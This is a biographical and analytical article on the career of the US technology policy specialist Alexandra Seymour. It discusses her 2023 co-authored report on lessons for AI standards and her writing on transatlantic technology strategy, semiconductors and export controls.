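# Alexandra Seymour: career and public positions on AI standards, technology strategy and cybersecurity

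## Education and career

Alexandra Seymour is an American specialist in technology and cybersecurity policy. As of late July 2026, she is senior director of government affairs at Playground Global, a venture capital firm that backs startups working on difficult science and engineering. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Until earlier in 2026, she was a senior official in the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates national cybersecurity policy. Before that, she worked at the Pentagon, for committees in both houses of Congress, at an AI security startup and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies defense and foreign policy. Sezaneh Seymour, who also works on cyber policy, is a different person.

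Most of the public record of Seymour's career consists of short biographies from her employers and event hosts. The subject or her office usually supplies the text on which such biographies are based, and several of hers share whole phrases, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They give almost no dates. Most of the dates come from official House lists, press reports, a blog post and a podcast recording, and in several cases these sources show only that she held a job by a certain day.

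### Education and early work

Seymour holds a BA in politics from Washington and Lee University in Lexington, Virginia. The fullest account of what she did next is *Alexandra Seymour*, a CNAS staff biography from her time there that has since been updated to call her a former fellow. It lists early work on Capitol Hill, at the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank in Washington) and in the private sector supporting US Navy acquisition, the process by which the Navy buys ships, equipment and services. CNAS doesn't name the congressional office or the company, and gives no job titles or dates for this period, so the order of the three is uncertain. Because she had already worked on Capitol Hill, her committee jobs in the 2020s were a return to Congress.

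### The first Trump administration

She then held three posts in the federal government. She worked in the Office of Strategic Communications at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. At the Department of Defense, she wrote speeches for the deputy secretary and, in a separate job, was a senior advisor to the official in charge of counternarcotics and global threats, a deputy assistant secretary. In the advisory job, according to CNAS, she worked on policy against transnational organized crime and on "counter-threat finance", which means finding and cutting off the money that hostile or criminal groups depend on.

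Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* confirms that she held all three posts during Donald Trump's first term (January 2017 to January 2021). No biography gives a year for any of them.

The department gave her the Office of the Secretary of Defense Award for Outstanding Achievement and the Secretary of Defense Medal for Outstanding Public Service during those years. The biographies list both awards but not the reasons for them.

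CNAS calls her "a communicator at heart", and two of these three jobs were in communications. The other was an advisory post on crime and money. Her first recorded work on AI was with her next employer.

### CalypsoAI

Seymour worked at CalypsoAI, a startup that CNAS describes as working on AI security and validation. Security here means protecting AI systems against attack and misuse, and validation means testing whether a system performs as its users need before they rely on it. She was first chief of staff to the chief executive and then public policy manager.

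Her years at the company are also undocumented. CNAS puts the job after her government service and before her fellowship, and her work at CNAS starts in 2022, so she probably joined CalypsoAI around the start of the decade. The later biographies from Hudson and from event hosts mention only the chief of staff job and leave the company unnamed. The second job is arguably the more relevant one for her later career, since it was her first known post devoted to public policy on AI. It also means that she had worked for a company with a commercial interest in the testing of AI before she wrote about how governments and industry should set standards for it. (A standard is an agreed rule, guideline or measure for how to make, test or describe a product or process.)

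### CNAS, George Mason and the link to CSET

Seymour was an associate fellow in CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, which Martijn Rasser directed. She researched AI, defense innovation, semiconductors, 5G and 6G mobile networks, standards and the technology workforce. Her documented work there runs from 2022 to May 2023, and she contributed to a report on technology strategy for the United States and Europe during that time.

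She was also a visiting fellow at the National Security Institute of George Mason University, in Virginia, at the same time. The institute's *Alexandra Seymour in the News* lists nine items dated from 15 October 2022 to 8 June 2023. She wrote two of them, gave CBS News an interview about smartphone apps and privacy for a third, and was quoted as an expert in the other six. Four of the nine headlines concern China or Taiwan, including those of a Wired story on Chinese exports of face recognition and a Diplomat story on the Pentagon's blacklisting of the drone maker DJI.

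Seymour also co-wrote a report on lessons for AI standards, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security. The report credits her as a former CNAS fellow, and neither CNAS nor Hudson lists a job at CSET in its account of her career. This suggests that she was an outside contributor and never a member of CSET's staff.

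### The Senate Commerce Committee

By June 2023 Seymour had joined the staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. *Rethinking STEM Credentialing*, an Outside the Beltway blog post about an article on technical training that she had published on 8 June, introduces her as someone who "recently became" a professional staff member of the committee. The National Security Institute still listed her as a visiting fellow on her article, possibly only because she had written it before changing jobs. The blog post and the end of her documented work at CNAS suggest that she moved in the late spring of 2023.

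Professional staff members are policy specialists who prepare a congressional committee's hearings, draft and negotiate bills, and brief its members. Seymour covered AI, quantum technology and the implementation of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes U.S. semiconductor factories and authorizes research spending.

Sources differ on how senior her role was on these subjects. INSA's *Alexandra Seymour*, a speaker biography from an association for intelligence and national security professionals, describes her as leading the committee's policy work on all three. Nextgov/FCW reported that she advised the committee on them. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is safer to rely on because Nextgov/FCW's reporters had less reason to present her favorably.

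### The Congressional Staff Association on AI

While working in Congress, Seymour helped to found the Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence (CSA.ai), an official association for staff of both chambers and both parties, and was its president. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence (CSA.ai)*, it aims to equip congressional staff to deal with AI through educational events, bipartisan discussion and contact with companies and other interested groups. Members of Congress cover many subjects and rely on their aides for technical detail, so such an association can affect legislation indirectly by shaping what aides know and whom they hear from.

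On 21 October 2024, Morgan Reed, president of a trade group for small app developers, wrote to the association's executive board. In the letter, *Ensuring Small Business Voices are Heard in AI Policy Discussions*, Reed (2024) argued that large technology companies often play a key role in shaping AI policy and offered to put his members in direct touch with CSA.ai.

The association does not appear in Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Staff Organizations (CSOs)* (2024), the House's official register of such groups as of 15 July 2024, but the letter shows that it had an executive board three months later. It may have existed informally earlier. The next Congress's register, Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Staff Organizations (CSOs)* (2025), includes it as of 21 February 2025, with two Republican and two Democratic representatives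 as chairs: Mark Green, Zach Nunn, Ted Lieu and Donald Beyer. Seymour is the first of the two aides listed under Green's name.

### The House cybersecurity subcommittee

The register lists aides under the member who employs them, so the same entry shows that Seymour had left the Senate for the House by 21 February 2025. Green, a Tennessee Republican, chaired the House Homeland Security Committee at the time. Seymour became staff director of its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. The subcommittee deals with digital security and critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water, finance and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country.

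The register does not give her title. The earliest firm date for her as staff director is 23 July 2025, when she spoke on a cybersecurity symposium panel that the Homeland Security and Defense Forum (2025) later released as a podcast. The forum identified her as staff director for the Republican majority. She and Moira Bergin, her counterpart for the Democratic minority, discussed a law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire on 30 September.

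A majority staff director plans a subcommittee's hearings, manages its staff and moves its bills forward. INSA credits Seymour with leading the committee's legislation and oversight on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. This was her first documented post in charge of a policy staff.

That same year, the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a think tank, gave her its Excellence in Action award. Hudson Institute's *Alexandra Seymour*, her most recent biography, lists the award but does not specify whether it was for her work in the House or in her next job.

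### The Office of the National Cyber Director

Some time after the July 2025 symposium, Seymour moved to the White House as principal deputy assistant national cyber director for policy. It was her second time serving in a Trump administration.

Congress created ONCD in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The president appoints the national cyber director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director is the president's principal advisor on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director* describes a remit that includes data protection, deterrence of malicious activity online, technology supply chain security, diplomacy over how states should behave in cyberspace, and the effect of new technologies on the country's defenses. The director leads coordination of the National Cyber Strategy across federal agencies and assesses how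 well and how cost-effectively they carry it out.

INSA and Hudson both describe Seymour as "the principal staff member responsible for" forming, coordinating and implementing national cybersecurity policy. That is a large claim for a deputy, and the identical wording suggests that both descriptions come from a single text. Anjelica Dortch, who handles cybersecurity policy for a trade association of community banks, gave the claim some support when she told Nextgov/FCW that Seymour had been an "invaluable collaborator" on the National Cyber Strategy and on renewing the information-sharing law. Dortch's industry had worked with Seymour, so her praise is better evidence of what Seymour worked on than of how well she did it.

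Her planned departure became public on 28 May 2026, when Nextgov/FCW reported, citing two unnamed people, that she would leave within the next week. ONCD did not respond to the reporters, who could not establish where she was going. PYMNTS's *White House Cyber Policy Official Plans Exit*, which summarized the same report, gave the timing as within two weeks. By late July, Hudson described the White House job as a past one. She therefore left between the end of May and late July 2026, most likely in early June if Nextgov/FCW's sources were right. The sources gave no reason for her departure, which came amid a dispute over how the administration should respond to AI models capable of hacking.

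### Playground Global and Hudson

At Playground Global, Seymour helps the firm and the companies it invests in deal with governments. According to Hudson Institute, she advises on policy and on how companies should position themselves toward regulators. She helps them obtain "non-dilutive" funding, such as grants and government contracts, which doesn't require founders to give up shares. She also looks for buyers, including governments, in allied democracies, and for products with both civilian and military uses. She leads the firm's global strategy for new computing and automation technologies, with a focus on Asia-Pacific partnerships.

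Her fellowship at Hudson covers AI and other emerging technologies, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and technology cooperation between the United States and its allies. Nonresident fellows are affiliated with a think tank but are not among its full-time resident scholars, and many have a main job elsewhere. Seymour's two roles overlap because she also works on closer cooperation with allies on advanced computing for Playground, whose companies could gain from the public funding and foreign partnerships that such cooperation brings. Both posts are therefore relevant to anything she publishes through Hudson on these subjects.

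She is also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy organization. Term memberships are for younger professionals and last a fixed number of years.

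## The 2023 report on lessons for AI standards

In 2022, CNAS and CSET ran a series of workshops on how older industries set their standards and what AI could learn from them. Seymour, then at CNAS, wrote up the results with Mina Narayanan, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren of CSET, which published the report in November 2023. *Repurposing the Wheel* argues that standard-setting is an old problem with a long record to study. The International Organization for Standardization alone has more than 24,000 standards.

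### Why AI standards are hard to write

AI has no universally agreed definition, which makes it difficult to agree on what to measure. The four authors tried to write recommendations that would suit many of the competing definitions instead of choosing one.

AI also changes quickly, so a standard for one kind of model may not stay useful for long. Its risks depend on its use, and testing that suits an online shop would be far too light for a weapons system.

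Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets a standard, through methods such as testing, inspection, auditing and certification.

In 2023 the main American guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released that January. NIST is the US agency that develops measurements and voluntary technical guidance. Organizations can choose to use its framework to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems.

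CalypsoAI, Seymour's former employer, was among the companies that wanted more emphasis on testing. In a comment on a draft of the framework, it urged NIST to add independent testing before an AI system goes into use. It argued that automation could cut such testing from months to days or hours. The comment served the company's commercial interest in testing and has no named author, so it is evidence of the company's position and not of Seymour's.

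### The working group and its findings

The CNAS and CSET working group met five times between July and October 2022. Its members came from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and most had experience with AI. Invited speakers presented five cases, covering banks, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. The group looked at how long each step of standard-setting took, who had to take part and what went well or badly. The report lists six findings and 11 recommendations drawn from these discussions.

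| Finding | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment should cover how AI systems and other entities depend on one another | 1. Critical infrastructure operators track these dependencies. 2. White House budget and science offices require agencies to identify the resulting risks. |
| Testing should match the risk and take account of later changes | 3. The Pentagon sets triggers for stricter testing of military AI. 4. Agencies set up re-testing processes and share them. |
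| Smaller companies need help with compliance | 5. Congress creates a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department. |
| Outside organizations can remove barriers to using standards | 6. The White House budget office orders a study on who should accredit certifiers. 7. Professional organizations fund access to standards, protect whistleblowers and collect anonymous risk reports. |
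| Governance need not always take the form of regulation | 8. The United States opens G7 talks on an international body that would list unsafe AI actors. 9. NIST opens an online portal for news of technical advances. |
| Standards need coordination and regular checks | 10. Standard-setting bodies hold biannual summits. 11. NIST supports testbeds that monitor whether AI standards work. |

This method is better at producing ideas than at testing them. The organizers looked for fields with well-established standards, so the group did not study any industry where standard-setting had failed outright. Some speakers had also worked inside the systems under discussion, including a director at BSI, the British standards body, and a former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. Insiders can explain how a process works, but five presentations can't prove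 that its lessons apply to AI.

Others have since used a similar approach. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) looks to other sectors for ways to make AI systems and rules work together, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* does the same for AI testing.

### Banks and permitted ranges

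Banking supervisors worry that one bank's failure will bring down others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore rates banks on their size, complexity, cross-border activity, links to other institutions and how easily others could replace them. Supervisors use the ratings to make the most important banks hold more capital to absorb losses.

Narayanan and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to track similar indicators for their AI systems, because a flaw in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that by 2023 supported products from Instacart, Salesforce and Snapchat.

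The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has a more flexible standard. The authors say it sets a range for the debt that a large bank may hold relative to its assets, and the bank chooses a point within that range. The speaker on banking told the group that banks typically choose the maximum, which brings the most profit despite the higher risk. The authors conclude that anyone who writes a range into a standard should expect most businesses to choose the more profitable end.

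Suppose an AI standard let developers test a new model for two to eight weeks before release. Under competitive pressure, most would probably test for two, so the people writing the standard would have to make sure two weeks was enough. The evidence from banking is one speaker's observation, without figures, but the lesson depends more on the competitive incentive than on that evidence.

### Slow rules and help with compliance

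In the workplace safety case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took over seven years on average to develop and issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, according to a Government Accountability Office study cited in the report. The speakers said OSHA's seven-stage process can take 10 to 12 years. Workers or businesses then almost always challenge the new standard in court. An AI standard that took this long would probably describe technology that few people still used. Even NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, took four years to update, which the report describes as too slow for AI.

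Private organizations can move faster than governments on standards. The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, runs the LEED standard for green buildings and can update it without going through a regulatory process. Governments can adopt such a standard later, as the US government did for its own buildings.

Private standards also have drawbacks. Companies may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read a standard, even one the law requires them to follow, and they may look for the most lenient certifier. The 2023 report therefore recommends funds to help smaller firms buy access, and accreditation bodies to check the certifiers. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) makes a broader case for private, voluntary AI standards, calling them a "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out ideal governance.

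OSHA also separates the staff who give advice from those who enforce the rules. Its compliance specialists run seminars and explain the rules, and in fiscal year 2022 they carried out over 6,200 outreach activities. Other officers inspect workplaces, usually without notice, and issue fines. A small business can ask for a free visit from a state consultant, who does not report violations to enforcement staff, so the business can get help without giving evidence against itself. Enforcement inspections stop until the consultant closes the case, and the business must fix the problems by then.

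The report proposes a similar service for AI, starting with a pilot office in the Commerce Department. It cites a European Union estimate that a small business without a quality management system would pay a couple of hundred thousand euros to bring one high-risk AI product into compliance.

But OSHA's advice is attractive to companies partly because they may otherwise face an inspection and a fine. As the authors acknowledge, Congress had not passed any federal AI regulation in 2023. The office they proposed could have helped companies prepare for future rules, but it would have had no penalties to suspend, so companies would have had less reason to call.

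### Predicate creep

The medical device case contains the report's most detailed warning. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, always need thorough testing. For some lower-risk devices, a manufacturer can use a faster route if it shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or new ones that raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

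This works because engineers can usually trace a device's risks to particular features. For example, an electric current above a certain strength can electrocute someone. If a new device has no new kinds of risk, the FDA can reuse what it learned from the old one.

Predicate creep occurs when small changes to a device add up. A manufacturer can modify a device several times without a new approval, as long as each change seems harmless by itself. The result may be very different from the device originally tested, and the changes may interact in unexpected ways.

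The same thing could happen with AI. For example, a clinic might use a model to pick out urgent messages from patients. Testers find that version 1 misses 2% of urgent messages, and the clinic approves it. Every few months, the clinic fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data). Under the clinic's rule, a new version needs no full test if its miss rate is at most one percentage point higher than the previous version's.

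- Version 2 learns from a second clinic's messages and misses 3%.
- Version 3 learns to handle messages in Spanish and misses 4%.
- Version 4 learns a new set of medical codes and misses 5%.
- Version 5 learns to sort messages faster and misses 6%.

Every update passes, yet version 5 misses three times as many urgent messages as the version the clinic approved. If the clinic had compared each update with version 1, it would have stopped at version 3.

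Real cases could be harder to catch than the example, which assumes that the clinic measures the right thing. Narayanan and colleagues point out that researchers have a limited understanding of how changes to a model's training data or size affect its behavior. An update could cause a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. A model's risks can also change without an update, because two equivalent copies may react differently to the settings where people use them. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that substantial equivalence may hold only roughly, and only for AI systems not yet in real use.

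The 2023 report recommended that federal agencies review AI systems that affect safety or rights at least once a year and after any significant change. It also recommended that agencies specify how many changes, and how large, should trigger a new test. Nobody yet knew where to set those limits, so the report called for NIST and others to research them.

They found a related weakness at the Pentagon, which decides how rigorously to test a system based largely on its cost or how the department acquires it. A program that costs at least $3.065 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars, gets closer scrutiny. But a cheap AI tool can do serious harm if it gives a commander bad advice, so they wanted separate triggers for AI.

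### Would public blacklists work on AI companies?

The most ambitious recommendation draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, the FATF publishes the names of countries that enforce these standards poorly. Countries on its "grey list" receive extra monitoring while they fix the problems. The FATF calls on its members to apply stricter checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on its "black list". By the FATF's own count, 72 of 98 listed countries improved their systems and came off the lists.

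The 2023 report calls the lists effective and proposes an equivalent for AI that would name both countries and companies. But the removal of 72 of 98 countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FATF decides which countries come off and there is no comparison with similar countries that it never listed. Some of the listed countries might have reformed anyway.

It's also doubtful that the same pressure would work on companies. A blacklisted country suffers because foreign banks treat its transactions with suspicion, which can affect its whole economy. An AI company would suffer only if customers, investors or governments took their money elsewhere. A company that depends on public contracts might give in quickly, but one with few competitors might ignore the list.

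The criteria are also a problem, because the FATF judges countries against agreed standards, which AI lacks. Under the 2023 report's proposal, companies would go on the grey list for "questionable conduct" and on the black list for a documented history of unsafe behavior and resistance to change. Companies could easily dispute either judgment, and G7 governments might hesitate to shame their own leading firms. The lists would probably work better if governments refused to buy from blacklisted companies, but that would come close to regulation.

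### Measuring whether standards work

Even an established standard may have uncertain effects. The authors cite research by Louise Mozingo and Ed Arens, who found that LEED buildings produced 50% less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional buildings, 48% less from solid waste and 5% less from transportation. They also cite later work by Fiona Greer and colleagues that suggests a looser link between LEED and environmental results. Developers have their own financial reasons to save water and energy, so it is hard to know what they would have done without LEED.

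Cybersecurity has a similar problem, because attackers keep changing their methods. The report suggests starting with simple measures, such as comparing how often different organizations suffer incidents, and improving those measures over time.

The problem was still unsolved in 2026. AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) proposes using a "theory of change", which sets out the steps by which a standard should lead to its intended result so that evaluators can check them.

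### Seymour's part in the report

Seymour finished her work on the report in May 2023, about six months before CSET published it. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, with over 100 provisions for federal agencies. The report refers to this order repeatedly, and recommendation 2 concerns guidance that the order required. Someone other than Seymour, presumably one or more of her co-authors, must have added these passages.

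The report notes that its authors completed many of the recommendations before the order, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't credit sections to individual writers. Seymour shares responsibility for the report's general approach, but no recommendation is known to be hers alone.

### What had happened by late 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In April 2025, his budget office issued new guidance that still required agencies to follow minimum risk practices for high-impact AI.

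*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes a shift in the debate in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia from a focus on harm towards productivity and innovation, though risk management remains an aim. Lawfare noted that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST slides from March 2026 list as aims voluntary agreements to test advanced models for national security risks before release, and a leading American role in technical standards (NIST, 2026). The second aim fits a wider federal effort to promote American AI cybersecurity standards abroad.

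The problem of defining AI got worse on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for federal law, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the term's meaning and use were still causing confusion.

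Several of the 2023 recommendations have partial counterparts in recent federal work, although there is no evidence that the CSET report prompted them:

- **Testbeds:** In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades AI models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported. The authors of the 2023 report wanted testbeds that would also show whether the standards themselves worked.
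- **Evaluation methods and terms:** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. NIST (2026) also drafted common terms for attacks on AI systems, partly to inform other standards.
- **Risk reporting:** More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information as future work, three years after the authors proposed anonymous reporting through professional organizations.
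- **Military testing:** The Pentagon issued the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). But in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized the department for halving its operational testing office, which she took as a sign that it wanted faster adoption with less rigor.

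A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes Executive Order 14409, issued after the 2023 report, for letting the same authority set standards for advanced models and verify compliance. The proposal would use federally funded research centers as outside assessors. The 2023 report had suggested using such a center only to study how to accredit certifiers.

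The proposed Commerce Department compliance office and international blacklist do not appear to exist. The White House has instead sought voluntary commitments. Technology executives signed a framework for self-regulation in September 2026, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Like the 2023 proposal, this is governance without regulation, but it relies on companies to police themselves rather than on outside pressure.

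*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites the CSET report for the general point that standards support good governance through consistent measurement.

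## Her writing on technology competition, allies and skilled workers

Seymour had dealt with standards in an earlier, broader CNAS report on how the United States and Europe could compete with authoritarian states in technology. In 2023 she was the sole author of two articles, one on semiconductors and one on technical training. She also commented in the press on export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad.

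All of this dates from 2022 and 2023. As of late July 2026, Hudson Institute listed no publications by her, and she has no known signed articles since leaving the White House. Her views may have changed since then.

A few other pieces may be hers, but the evidence is too weak to attribute them to her. *US Must Lead New Transatlantic Alliance on Tech* (RealClearPolicy, May 2022) makes a similar case for working with Europe. Her biographies list RealClearPolicy among the outlets that have carried her commentary, but the site's summary of the article names no author. CNAS lists two more titles under her name, "Data Privacy" and "From the USA, a Warning for Democracies", but the same list also credits her with a news story on Taiwan that only quoted her.

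### A joint technology strategy with Europe

Seymour co-wrote CNAS's *Lighting the Path* (2022) with six others, including Martijn Rasser, who directed her program. Carisa Nietsche is listed first and the rest are in alphabetical order, so Seymour's place at the end doesn't show how much she wrote. She may have joined late, because CNAS's web page for the project behind the report, *Developing a Transatlantic Technology Strategy*, lists ten experts but not her. An economic analysis office in the US Air Force paid for part of the project.

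The seven authors start from the claim that authoritarian governments are using technology to entrench their rule, citing mass surveillance, control over supply chains and advances in new technologies. They expect this competition to shape the world's economic, political and military balance for decades. They argue that the United States and Europe would do better together than apart, but had no shared strategy in 2022.

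The report first proposes managing the disputes between the two sides. In announcing it, CNAS (2022) named privacy, antitrust, policy toward China, and digital sovereignty, which means a government's control over the data, networks and suppliers that its society depends on. On privacy, the report puts much of the burden on Washington. It describes Europe as "well ahead" in turning its views into law, warns that a patchwork of American laws may make security risks harder to manage, and calls on Congress to pass a national privacy law.

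The rest of the plan is a "protect and promote" agenda. Promoting means investing in talent and joint research, and choosing the technologies that matter most to both sides. Protecting means keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. The plan calls for the United States and Europe to align their export controls and their screening of foreign investments, because an American ban on selling a machine to China achieves little if a European company can sell a similar one. For "chokepoint" technologies, which only a few countries can supply, it proposes small coalitions, used sparingly. It also proposes talks on restricting investment in rival countries, and a new multilateral system for export controls. The main existing system for sensitive technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block changes.

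They apply this agenda to seven fields:

- In AI, they propose joint "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. They also want compatible standards under the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both still drafts at the time.
- In semiconductors, they want the two sides to coordinate subsidies without trying to outspend each other, and to limit what subsidized companies can invest in China.
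- In communications, they support open radio access networks, which let phone companies mix equipment from different suppliers, and a joint strategy for 6G.
- In quantum technology, they call for shared research security practices and a search for weak points in the supply chain.
- In biotechnology, they want regulatory reform and regular talks on biosecurity risks.
- In clean energy, they want both sides to map their dependence on raw materials and rely less on foreign suppliers.
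- In standard-setting, they want more trained specialists, incentives for companies to take part, and serious campaigns for leadership posts in standards bodies.

Much of the institutional structure for this already existed. The United States and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021. *US-EU trade and tech cooperation* (Schneider-Petsinger, 2022) describes its ten working groups, including one on technology standards and one on secure supply chains. Agreement on China was harder to reach. Three months before the report came out, Rasser told The Economist (2022) that governments could negotiate export controls on Russia because the economic impact was small, but that China would be much more difficult. Many American and European companies had large investments there.

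The biggest obstacle since then has been that many Europeans want to depend less on the United States too. The two sides cooperated closely on sanctions against Russia in early 2022 but then fell out over the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Rhodium Group's *Strengthening US-EU Cooperation on Technical Standards in an Era of Strategic Competition*. By February 2025, the EU was rushing to regulate AI, social networks and large American technology companies while Washington moved in the opposite direction, according to *US and European Economic Prosperity Starts With Tech*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* describes a European debate on technological sovereignty that is largely about dependence on the United States.

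In June 2026 the European Commission announced a Tech Sovereignty Package, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called it the most consequential step yet in Europe's digital agenda, though they represent American businesses that could lose sales. Two months later, DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) described a transatlantic "trust deficit" that had widened during the year, and attributed it to changed political priorities in Washington and Brussels.

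CEPA's *Tech 2030* argues for cooperating anyway. Europe lags in key digital technologies, and its decline would hurt the United States, since $1.3 trillion in goods crossed the Atlantic in 2023. This is a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't settle who writes the rules or whose companies supply Europe's cloud services. Seymour and her co-authors foresaw these disputes and based the rest of their plan on managing them. The disputes have since worsened, which weakens most of the plan. The small coalitions on chokepoint technologies are probably the least affected, because each needs only a few governments to agree on one product.

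### Protecting chip design

In December 2022, Congress passed a $1.7 trillion spending bill with money and supply chain rules for semiconductors. Seymour responded the next month in The Hill with *Semi-protecting semiconductors poses a risk to national security*. She supported subsidies for American chip factories because, by her estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC alone made about half of the world's semiconductors. But she opposed reproducing the entire supply chain in the United States. Japan and the EU were also investing, and she thought each partner should build on its own strengths.

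Seymour criticized the bill for concentrating on manufacturing, where the United States was weak, and neglecting design, where it led with 49% of the world market. A chip's design determines where people can use it and how efficiently it runs, and the design stage involves more research than any other. Yet the bill, at over 4,100 pages, dealt with design mainly through reports and strategies. It also had few references to intellectual property or to research security (protection against the theft and mishandling of research). She argued that entrepreneurs have little reason to develop a new design if others can copy it, and that foreign partners hesitate to join American research when its rules are unclear.

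She calls all this "protectionism", although the article doesn't ask for tariffs. She means subsidies for domestic production and stronger safeguards for American inventions.

She recalls that in the 1970s industry leaders fought off an attempt to cover chips under the Copyright Act, because manufacturers relied on studying one another's designs. She doesn't mention the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which gave chip layouts ten years of protection while still allowing reverse engineering. Patents and trade secret law also apply to chips, so American designers already had legal protection in 2023, and her argument works better as a call for enforcement. Even then, an American court can do little about a stolen design that a company uses and sells in China.

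Steinfeld (2025) warns in *Chips, China, and Choke Points* that domestic chip subsidies can backfire and undermine their own national security goals. Seymour's plan to divide the work among allies might reduce that risk, but allies also compete for the same factories. CNAS (2025) placed more value on tracing supply chains than Seymour had. It recommended better tracing tools because without them companies are exposed to unforeseen shocks and governments may write imprecise policies.

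### Export controls on chips

On 7 October 2022, three months before Seymour's article, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to high-end chips, the equipment for making them and the know-how behind them. It tightened the rules substantially a year later, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts.

Athey (2023), in *Old tactics could slow China's advances in technology race*, quotes Seymour as saying that the controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI and quantum computing. He also reports her warning that China might learn to reach its goals with lower-end chips. She did not predict that China would produce more of them.

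Later events partly supported her view. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a low-cost, high-performing AI model. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had limited to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 was still a powerful AI chip, so the case supports Seymour's reasoning more than her literal prediction.

China also adapted by making better chips. When Seymour spoke to Athey, Chinese factories supplied only low-end processors for products such as cars and appliances, according to Fortune (2023). Later that year it emerged that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had produced a much more advanced 7-nanometer processor for Huawei. SMIC may have used foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, that it bought legally before the controls, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website.

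The United States had agreed with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023 to restrict exports of such equipment, forming the kind of small coalition that the 2022 CNAS report had recommended. Even three friendly governments took almost a year to carry out the agreement. Japan's rules took effect in July, and the Dutch rules were not due to start until January 2024.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It concludes that technology controls will probably weaken over time. After American restrictions, Huawei developed its own technology, including an operating system, and came back "arguably stronger". The article also warns against taking comfort in an American lead, since the Soviet Union trailed in technology from the 1970s but remained dangerous for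 decades.

The controls also didn't cover older types of chips, a large part of the market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* points out that the controls limited China's access to advanced AI chips but did nothing to reduce its heavily subsidized production of older ones.

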